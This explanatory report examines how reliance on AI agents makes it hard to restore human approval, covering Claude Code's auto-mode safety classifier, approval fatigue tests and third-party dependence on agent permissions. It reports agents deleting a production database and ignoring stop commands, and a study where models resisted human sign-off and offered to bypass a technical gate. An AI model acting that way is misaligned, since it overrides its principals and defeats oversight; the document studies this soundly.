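A company could order its staff to work without AI, which METR could not do with volunteers. But staff who dislike the order may work slowly, quietly keep using AI or leave, any of which makes the agent harder to withdraw. Their answers about whether the firm can do without the agent are also likely to be biased. Margondai and colleagues predict that people will come to experience dependence as a preference, which they call preference inversion. If they are right, workers who have lost a skill may say they prefer the agent. The prediction is untested, and METR's data can't confirm it, because developers who withheld a task never showed whether they could have done it without AI. A manager can learn more by having staff do a sample of the work without the agent than by asking whether they need it.

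### More work than people can review

An organisation can become dependent without anyone losing skill or motivation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company where this appears to have happened with code review. Programmers there submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague can review before it is merged into the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

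The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviews also became more cursory. The share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

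The percentages don't show how much more reviewing people were doing. The table below converts them into approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |

To review 89% of pull requests again, people would have to review 276 of the 310, about 31% more than they do now. To comment on as large a share as before, they would have to comment on 121, nearly twice as many as now. The company could restore the rule that a colleague reviews every change, but its reviewers already have double their former load, so it would have to hire more of them, accept even more cursory reviews, or ship less code.

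The company became dependent by growing, not by cutting staff, since the number of reviewers went up. A firm that promises to keep all its staff could become dependent in the same way. If the invoice firm's clerk could check 50 invoices a day and the firm now receives 150, keeping her on the payroll would not be enough to make withdrawal practical. If she went back to checking every invoice, the backlog would grow by 100 a day.

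If the company withdrew the AI tools altogether, developers would also write fewer pull requests. He and colleagues' preferred estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been, so output would fall by about a third if developers went straight back to their old pace. Engineers would also have to maintain a larger codebase by hand, since it grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026. The gains from AI were concentrated in the newer parts of that code.

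There are several reasons for caution about this case. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the size of its effect is uncertain. The company is also unusually keen on AI and puts no limit on its use, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound. A change that no colleague reviews may still have a careful human author. Most importantly, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses some defects and maintenance problems, but they found no sudden drop in quality. The company may have given up reviews it didn't need, in which case it has come to depend on automated review but doesn't yet have a reason to withdraw it.

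Public code shows a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, up to the second quarter of 2026. Someone other than the pull request's author reviewed about 80% of those with no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. Weighting the data by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few prolific people produced it. Contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators had the lowest review rates, below 30%. However, only about half of this group's work was reviewed by people in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI can't be the only cause of their low rates.

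### Staff and procedures

A firm that does cut staff makes the shortage worse, and it may also lose what those staff knew. The invoice clerk knew which suppliers often sent the same invoice twice and whom to phone about a changed bank account. Unless she wrote this down, a new clerk would have to learn it by making mistakes.

Procedures change as well. When the clerk did the work, suppliers sent invoices in a form she could check quickly, and the firm kept a list of people who could approve unusual ones. Once the agent does the work, the firm may accept invoices in any format, because the agent can read them all. It may then promise to pay suppliers within a day, which the clerk could not manage but the agent can because it works at any hour. By this stage the old written procedure is out of date, and following it would break the firm's promise.

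A firm can also easily stop assigning anyone to the old method. It lets the clerk's bank login lapse, gives her desk to someone else and drops invoice checking from the training of new staff. Each step saves a little money and looks harmless while the agent is running. The firm can lose the ability to pay invoices by hand without anyone deciding to give it up, and it may notice only when the agent stops.

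Changing vendors would not reveal how much a company depends on AI agents. The company in He and colleagues' study dropped Cursor, one of its AI coding tools, in February 2026, after most of its developers had moved to another, Claude Code. Its output kept rising, and its engineers never had to go back to writing and reviewing all the code themselves.

### Outages as brief withdrawals

When an AI has an outage, everyone who uses it loses access, usually without warning. Outages therefore give some idea of what organisations can do without AI.

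On 2 June 2026, a widespread disruption hit Anthropic's Claude models. According to the technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026), it affected both the Claude Code programming tool and the connection through which other companies build Claude into their own software. Thoughtworks says that during such an outage, programmers work more slowly without their assistant, customers wait longer because the software that sorts their requests stops, and data processing that relies on the model to interpret text stops completely.

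A programmer whose AI assistant fails can still write code, though more slowly. A data process run by an AI agent stops when the agent fails, even if the company employs plenty of skilled people, because nobody is assigned to take over the work by hand.

A second outage, on 3 September 2026, hit three developers at once. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* puts the first reports between 6.23 and 7.45 am Pacific time and the last fix at 10.05. The cause remained unclear, although SpaceX said a failure at its Memphis data centre had affected xAI's chatbot Grok and some partners that rent computing capacity there. Some observers speculated that people who had lost Grok and Claude then overloaded OpenAI's services by switching to them. If so, their first response to losing one AI was to look for another. A company whose only backup was a second vendor would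 have had trouble that morning.

Neither Thoughtworks nor ITPro, both writing for companies that might want to prepare better, reports how much output anyone lost, and an analyst who warns ITPro about "cascading impacts" gives no figures. The outages are good evidence that AI services can fail together and that some processes halt when they do. They reveal little about how deep the dependence goes, because a company can get through two or three hours by waiting. The invoice firm could leave its invoices unpaid until lunchtime and lose nothing, yet it might still be unable to pay them by hand for a month. On the other hand, an outage gives no notice, while a planned withdrawal would leave time to find and train people.

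### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Researchers did measure the effects of an older and longer interruption in Italy. On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban late that month. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the sudden announcement to study how the ban affected programmers. They compared activity on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, in Italy and in other European countries.

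The first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), covered more than 8,000 professional users. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. This looked like evidence that programmers had come to depend on ChatGPT within months of its launch.

The later version, which Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) said superseded the first paper, reached a very different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* covered more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It found no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output, and only small falls in their more routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers became more productive. In the two business days after the ban, they were about 10% more likely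 to record any output on a given day, and the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute this to ChatGPT's frequent wrong answers about code at the time, which beginners lost time finding and correcting.

The 50% figure should therefore not be used as evidence of dependence. The revised result is also limited, since it covers only four working days on each side of the ban and measures output roughly, by whether people were active. Some Italian programmers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine, but the later study found little sign of this loss in the work of experienced programmers. As with METR's developers, people's feelings about losing an AI were a poor guide to how well they could work without it.

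The ban also left programmers free to use GitHub Copilot, a tool made for writing code, and there is tentative evidence that Italians got round the ban with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. ChatGPT had been public for only about four months and mostly answered questions, so few firms could have reorganised their staff or procedures around it. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, so a comparable ban there would interrupt far more of the work.

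## Why is it hard to go back to approving each action?

Claude Code, the programming agent that most developers in He and colleagues' study had adopted by early 2026, can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Some of those commands delete data or send it elsewhere. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user before each file change and each command, unless the user had told it not to. Anthropic has since changed that default and published a lot of unusually detailed data about the change, but the company has a commercial interest in showing that the change was safe.

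### From asking to auto mode

In March 2026 Anthropic released a preview of "auto mode", in which a second AI model, called a classifier, sorts proposed actions into safe and unsafe ones and decides whether each may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reports that at first only customers on Team plans could use it, and only after an administrator had approved it.

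Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, while most other actions, including most commands, go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't use them to get an action approved. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders those blocks. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude has to ask the user.

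Auto mode gives Claude no new tools. It replaces a checkpoint on each action with escalation by the classifier.

On 14 August, less than five months after the preview, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) told users who had already chosen a different default that they might see a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. (Cursor also uses a classifier to review its agent's actions.)

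Auto mode has been slower to become the default for Enterprise customers. In August Anthropic planned to make this change within about a month, but in its October update it still described the change as a future one, gave no reason for the delay, and promised to email administrators first. For now, Enterprise administrators can turn auto mode on for their own organisations.

Formal control over this increase in autonomy is about as good as it could be. A user can go back to approving each action by pressing Shift+Tab to change mode, and an administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation.

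### Users had already stopped approving each action

Many users had given up manual approval long before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

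Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, by watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions may have risen partly because these users approve fewer actions one by one. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may also have wanted to give Claude more autonomy from the start, so the comparison doesn't prove that individual users loosened their control over time.

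Watching also works only if the person can stop the agent in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an agent began deleting emails in bulk and carried on despite repeated commands to stop. Public reports can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a person may be watching an agent and still be unable to prevent the harm.

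By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same because a Python program can do almost anything on the computer. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

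These rules complicate any return to manual approval. Auto mode ignores the broadest ones but leaves them in the user's settings, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode. If a user had allowed every Python program, neither a person nor the classifier would then check those programs. To restore approval of each action, somebody would have to remove the rules that users had written for their own convenience, and many users would probably write them again.

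### What people catch when they do approve

Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, compared with the 93% it reported in March. It takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to them. But attentive users would also approve nearly every command if nearly all were safe, and Anthropic accepts that most probably were. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them a command they should refuse.

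Anthropic tested whether people would approve a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with a classifier's decisions on the same commands.

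The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, bringing back the prompts while keeping the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught just six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through.

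Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline may be because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. But even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands. If that is typical, fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the problem, and showing people fewer prompts would not be enough to make them read each one.

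### How far to trust the comparison

The setting may have made people look careless, because the testers were not working on their own code and a mistake could not destroy anything they valued. A programmer with a live customer database on the same computer would have more reason to read the prompt. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the test can't show whether people become more careful after a scare.

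The classifier's performance also depends on the command. It should do well on commands that are clearly dangerous whatever the user wants, but many actions are harmful only because the user didn't want them. In its March tests, Anthropic tried the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and it let through about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. An attentive user has an advantage here because she knows what she meant. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

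Sessions from real work showed the same pattern as the test. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, the AI took an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that caused harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval for their most sensitive work. That alone could make serious accidents more common in manual sessions, even if manual approval made each of those sessions safer.

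A good classifier probably stops more harm than the average user clicking through prompts, though likely by less than the 89 to 13.6 comparison suggests. Nobody has shown that it stops more harm than a careful reviewer who knows the system.

### The value of restored approval

All this reduces what the invoice firm would gain by bringing the clerk back. The firm's expected harm, *h*, counts only losses that the clerk would have prevented. Suppose forged invoices would cost the firm 100 a month if nobody checked payments. If a careful clerk would prevent 70 of that, *h* is 70, which exceeds the firm's withdrawal threshold of 65, so bringing her back is worthwhile. If she approves payments as the testers approved commands, she prevents only about 14. The firm would then give up a saving of 40 a month to avoid a monthly loss of 14, and would also pay 600 to make the change.

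By the same figures, removing human approval can reduce harm. With the inattentive clerk, the firm still pays about 86 of the 100 forged invoices each month. If it replaced her approval with an automatic check that stopped 89 of them, it would pay only 11. These rates come from a test on programming commands and may be quite wrong for invoices. But a firm can't assume that a human checkpoint is safer just because it came first, and a regulator who orders a firm to restore one should ask how many bad payments it stopped before.

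Requiring an agent to ask for approval may still help when the person answers carelessly, because an agent that has to ask may attempt less. Playtech.ro's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* reports on *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study of about 7,500 runs of four programming agents. In one comparison, removing one sentence about getting the user's consent raised the share of runs in which Claude Code went beyond its task from 0% to 17.1%. OpenHands, an agent built around asking permission to continue, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products. The products differ in many other ways, so the single-sentence comparison is the better evidence. It suggests that part of the benefit of an approval rule comes from its effect on the agent, and that counting only the commands people refuse would miss that part.

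### Work built on fewer interruptions

Customers have begun to organise work in ways that manual approval would interrupt. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 pm. It ran until 5 am and produced three pull requests. Under the old default, it would have stopped at the first approval prompt and waited for him to wake up. The same engineer often runs three or four sessions at once. At Garner Health, a healthcare company, a manager says the whole engineering organisation now follows a standard process that is "really only possible because of auto mode".

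These are success stories that Anthropic chose to publish, but the arithmetic behind them is easy to check. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Suppose an engineer runs four sessions and each interrupts her once every 45 minutes. With manual approval, each would interrupt her every five minutes, so she would face a prompt about every 75 seconds. She would have to run fewer sessions or stop reading the prompts, and the test with paid testers suggests that many people would stop reading.

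Some of the people who benefit most don't want to go back. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote that he "couldn't imagine going back to permission prompts", as Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default* reports. His team had used auto mode exclusively for months. If engineers elsewhere feel the same way, a manager who orders the prompts back can expect people to remove them, as Anthropic found its users had done in their settings.

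### An agent that argues to keep its autonomy

An agent might also object. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained some models to act as virtuous agents with their own judgement and others to accept human authority. In fictional workplaces, another AI playing a colleague then pressed each model over several messages to give up something, such as the right to act without approval. A judge model scored how strongly each one resisted, from 1 to 10. The models trained for virtue resisted significantly more, and the gap grew with more training. One of them, which reviewed documents for a law firm, scored 9. It refused to accept human sign-off on each decision, argued that its record was good and that review would slow the work, and offered to help urgent documents bypass any technical gate. The score deliberately excluded whether an objection was justified,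 and some of this model's arguments were reasonable ones that a human manager might make. The researchers also trained the models to have the dispositions they were testing, so the result shows that training can produce such resistance, but not that commercial agents resist in this way. The models trained to accept authority were more willing to help with harmful requests, so obedience was not simply safer.

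### Reviews that people might take seriously

If approving each action doesn't work well, a firm that wants a person back in control can have them review plans instead. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before a large task. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and describe the work in terms the user cares about. At the invoice firm, the clerk would review the week's payment schedule, including any new suppliers and changed bank accounts, instead of approving every payment.

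The 39% rejection rate shows that people read plans and are willing to refuse them. There isn't similar evidence for permission prompts. The rate doesn't show that people catch dangerous plans, because they may reject a plan when they prefer another design or forgot to mention something.

People who go back to approving each action may still follow the agent's judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which of two options the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time. So a person who reviews a plan may be approving the agent's preference, especially if the plan presents only one course of action. For the same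 reason, an agent that favoured keeping its own autonomy could be hard to overrule. A firm could ask the agent to set out alternatives without recommending one, or have the reviewer write down what she expects before seeing the plan, but there is no evidence yet that either remedy works.

Another option is to ask for approval only for the actions that matter most. Some of the auto mode users Vorwerck interviewed already do this. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each step by hand when Claude is working on live infrastructure. The manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and the Nuro engineer looks over Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. These users each chose to withdraw a little autonomy in work where they would have to answer for a mistake, which suggests that going back is much easier for one kind of action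 than for all of them.

Few actions might need approval. In Anthropic's February study, Claude judged that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public interface for developers were irreversible (emailing a customer, for example). An agent that asked only about those would interrupt once in every 125 actions on average. Claude had limited context, and a reversible action can still do a lot of harm before anyone reverses it, so the number of actions worth reviewing is probably higher. It would still be far smaller than the number of prompts under the old default.

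Rarer prompts won't help if people approve them out of habit, and the testers approved most dangerous commands even early in their sessions. For the worst cases, Anthropic has removed the option to approve. Its classifier should never allow Claude to send code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command herself. For other actions, a firm can test whether its reviewers are paying attention as Anthropic did, by occasionally planting bad requests that can do no harm and counting how many the reviewers refuse.

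## What happens when other companies' software relies on an agent's permissions?

A programmer who tires of auto mode can restore her own approval prompts without inconveniencing anyone else. But if another company has written software that works only while an agent holds a certain permission, whoever revokes that permission may break a product they have never used.

### Tokens, scopes and connectors

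Most online services have an application programming interface, or API, which is the set of requests they accept from other software. An email service's API might accept requests to search a mailbox, fetch a message or send one. Software that makes such a request has to prove that the account holder allowed it, usually with an access token. This is a long string of characters that the service issues after the account holder clicks "allow", so the software never sees the password.

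One way to withdraw autonomy from an agent is to narrow the scope of its token, meaning the kinds of request the token allows. Gmail has one scope for reading mail and another for sending it. An agent whose token covers both can answer a message on its own. If the account holder replaces that token with one that covers only reading, the agent can still suggest a reply, but a person has to send it.

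A connector is ready-made software that links an agent to a service's API. Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of AI product and service, so ten products and fifty services could need 500. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, an open standard under which each product and each service needs only one piece of software, which would be 60 in this example. A mail connector built to this standard gives any compatible agent a list of tools, such as "search mail" and "send message". The agent picks a tool and fills in the details, and the connector turns this into an API request with the token attached.

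Revoking a token takes seconds. The account holder or the email service cancels it, and the agent's next request fails. (Many tokens also expire within hours, but the software normally renews them without asking anyone.)

### Three companies and one mailbox

Suppose a firm that sells accounting software lets an agent read and send its sales team's mail. It also subscribes to another company's scheduling product, which works through the agent. When a prospective buyer asks for a demonstration, the agent reads the message, the scheduling product picks a free half-hour, and the agent sends the invitation. The firm's sales process depends on this, because the firm promises on its website to reply within ten minutes, and its sales database assigns a salesperson only after recording a sent invitation.

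The agent's maker then hears that another agent emailed confidential files to a stranger, and sensibly decides that its own agent must get a person's approval before sending mail. But the invitation now waits in a queue that nobody at the accounting firm knows about, and no program reports an error. The scheduling product gets no confirmation, so it releases the half-hour. The database has no record of an invitation, so no salesperson phones the buyer, who goes elsewhere.

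The agent's maker could hardly have foreseen this. It knows that the scheduling company is a customer, but not who subscribes to the scheduling product or what those subscribers have promised their own buyers. The email provider knows only that the agent has a token. If 40 companies have built products on the agent and each has 500 subscribers, 20,000 organisations rely on the permission, but the maker can contact only the 40 companies directly.

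Agents probably make such dependence harder to trace than ordinary software does. An engineer can search an ordinary program's code for every request it makes, but an agent chooses among its tools as it works, so even the scheduling company may not know which permissions its product uses.

Hyrum's law, named after the Google software engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will rely on each thing it observably does, whether or not its documentation promises it. The agent's maker never promised that invitations would go out within a minute, but they always did, so the scheduling company treated a five-minute delay as a failure. Requiring human approval would break the company's product even if a person approved every invitation, because people take longer than five minutes. Replacing a model can have similar effects. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model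 Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google planned to redirect requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones from 1 December 2026, which would keep customers' code running but change the answers, speed and cost.

### Who pays for the disruption

Suppose the invoice firm's suppliers have written software that reads the agent's payment notices, and would have to spend 900 in total to adapt if the firm withdrew the agent's autonomy. Withdrawal would then cost 1,500 in all, and the withdrawal threshold over 24 months would be 102.5 if everyone's costs counted. But the firm pays only its own 600, so its threshold stays at 65. At *h* = 80, the firm would gain 360 by withdrawing the agent's autonomy, while its suppliers would lose 900.

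Other companies' reliance on a permission deters the party that can revoke it only if those companies can pass some of their costs back to that party, for example by taking their business elsewhere or complaining to a regulator. If the suppliers could pass back a third of their 900 in costs, the firm's threshold would rise to 77.5.

Two older cases, neither of which involves AI agents, show how much difference this makes.

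### Facebook and friends' data

Facebook once let people who installed an app share their friends' data with it without asking the friends. On 30 April 2014, the company announced that apps would lose access to this data, except for friends who used the same app. The change applied immediately to new apps, while existing ones had a year to adapt.

Most apps lost access on schedule, but Facebook disclosed in written answers to a committee of the US Congress in June 2018 that it had given 61 companies, including the delivery firm UPS and the dating app Hinge, extensions of up to six months. Some companies apparently kept access for longer. That December, a British parliamentary committee published internal Facebook documents that listed Airbnb and Netflix among the companies with continued access. Facebook replied that such companies had received only lists of friends, and no private information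 about those friends. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2019 that Facebook had continued to share friends' data with some apps until at least June 2018, more than four years after the announcement.

Few of the many thousands of apps that used the platform got exceptions. Some larger companies could negotiate, but small developers had no way to delay the change. Facebook could also act much faster when it wanted to. In January 2013, on the day Twitter launched the video app Vine, Facebook cut off Vine's access to the tool that let new users find their Facebook friends.

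Competition regulators did not delay either decision. In December 2020, nearly eight years after the Vine decision, the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook, partly over its treatment of rival apps. A judge rejected that part of the case the next year because the events were too old and because American law generally lets a company refuse to deal with its competitors.

### Third-party cookies in Chrome

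A third-party cookie is a small file that a company stores in someone's browser while they visit another company's website. Advertisers use these cookies to recognise the same person across many sites. Google announced in January 2020 that its Chrome browser would stop supporting them, and then changed its plans repeatedly.

| Date | Google's plan |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Remove third-party cookies within two years |
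| June 2021 | Finish removing them by late 2023 |
| July 2022 | Begin removing them in the second half of 2024 |
| January 2024 | Block them for 1% of users as a test |
| April 2024 | Begin removing them for everyone in early 2025 |
| July 2024 | Keep them, and ask users to choose |
| April 2025 | Keep them, without a new prompt |

Google gave up after five years and three months. During the 1% test, it let services other than advertising apply for temporary exemptions if they needed more time, but it never got as far as deciding which exemptions should last.

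Websites' and advertisers' heavy reliance on these cookies can't be the whole explanation, because Apple's Safari began blocking all third-party cookies by default in March 2020 and kept doing so. Apple had no large web advertising network to protect, and advertisers could still track people who used Chrome, the most popular browser. If Chrome had blocked the cookies too, advertisers would have had few alternatives.

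They also had help from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which opened an investigation in January 2021 out of concern that the change would weaken rival advertising companies while Google kept its own data about users. In February 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Google, including a promise not to remove the cookies until the regulator's concerns were resolved, so Google could no longer choose the date alone. The regulator never required Google to keep the cookies permanently, and Google's own advertising customers also used them, so it is hard to tell how much of the final decision was due to the regulator and how much to Google's own interest.

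### OpenAI and Cursor

The agent cases of 2025 and 2026 concern access to models, prices and data. They are evidence about how companies revoke permissions, but none of them involved returning decisions to a person.

SpaceX completed its purchase of the company behind Cursor, the AI coding tool, on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, so that developers would have more time, but said Cursor would get no future models.

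Cursor seemed able to cope. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could also keep reaching OpenAI's models with their own API keys or through cloud services such as Microsoft Azure. Cursor also had a substitute from its new owner. Every Cursor plan already included Grok 4.5, which Cursor had released jointly with Musk's AI business, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

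OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, 96 days after the original notice, it announced a deal to keep its models in the product, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the deal also brought the more advanced Astra models to the tool and strengthened the protections on how SpaceX could use OpenAI's models and their outputs.

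There is only weak evidence that developers' reliance on the models forced OpenAI to back down. Clubic relays three guesses from the news site TechCrunch: that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, that SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI in a product it had just bought for $60 billion, and that SpaceX would like OpenAI to become a large customer of its data centres. None of these is confirmed. OpenAI also got stronger protections, which suggests that the threat to leave helped it bargain. Concern for developers probably explains the length of the notice better than it explains the reversal.

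### Anthropic's limits on third-party agents

Anthropic sells Claude subscriptions at a flat monthly price. Early in 2026, many subscribers began using them to run OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model act as an agent and can run around the clock. The Chinese outlet 字母榜 says in *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026) that Anthropic responded with a server change that suddenly stopped OpenClaw and several other outside tools from working. In February, Anthropic revised its terms to restrict subscription logins to its own products.

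Anthropic acted more formally in April. An email to customers, copied in Hacker News' *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, said that from noon Pacific time on 4 April, subscriptions would no longer cover outside harnesses, starting with OpenClaw. Customers could keep using them only by paying for extra usage, and Anthropic offered a one-time credit. A blogger who had built on the old arrangement wrote in *Anthropic Just Closed the Subscription Loophole* (2026) that the change took effect within 24 hours of its announcement. Anthropic's stated reason, quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), was that the tools put "an outsized strain on our systems".

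The Next Web (2026) put the increase in users' costs at up to 50 times their previous monthly spending. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst who had relied on his OpenClaw assistant every day found that it would now cost him $25 to $50 a day, which he considered unacceptable. Anthropic still went ahead on the date it had set. It left customers a way to keep their agents running, so this was closer to a steep price rise than to a revocation.

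Anthropic announced a second change but paused it on the day it was due to start. According to the code editor company Zed (2026), Anthropic said on 13 May that from 15 June subscriptions would stop covering use through its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building Claude into other software. Such use would draw on a separate monthly credit instead. 字母榜 reports that the pause came about two hours after Anthropic announced that the change had begun. Anthropic told customers in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) that outside apps would still draw on their subscription limits for the time being, and confirmed in an update on 7 October that SDK use still did.

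字母榜 says that developers' anger over the April ban led Anthropic to rethink it and plan the separate credit. The support page gives no reason for pausing that plan. Further complaints may have contributed, since the people affected were paying customers who could switch to another model, and the 33 days' notice gave Zed and others time to work out what they would lose. If so, giving notice makes organised resistance more likely, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to act without warning.

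Despite the pause, Anthropic tightened other rules. *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026) reports a ban on reselling subscriptions through outside intermediaries, due to take effect on 12 November. Anthropic could enforce the ban by slowing or ending a customer's access.

### A cut-off after stolen tokens

After a security incident, companies can revoke an agent's permissions without negotiation. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, and used them to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales records. Google's security researchers said the thefts began by 8 August and might have affected more than 700 organisations. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce, without giving customers any notice or extensions.

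Eight days later Salesforce disabled its connections to Salesloft's other products too. It restored those on 7 September but left Drift disconnected. Companies that had connected Drift to their sales records suddenly lost a working product, but they had little reason to object, because the tokens that connected it were also exposing their customers' data. An agent vendor that narrows a permission before any attack will find the change harder to justify, since its customers will see the disruption and may never see the harm it prevented.

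### Why some cut-offs go through

The table compares the cases, including OpenAI's routine retirement of GPT-5 and several related models, which TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) describes.

| Permission or service | Notice | Exceptions or relief | Time to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends' data on Facebook | 1 year for existing apps | 61 disclosed extensions, and some longer arrangements | At least 4 years, by the US regulator's account |
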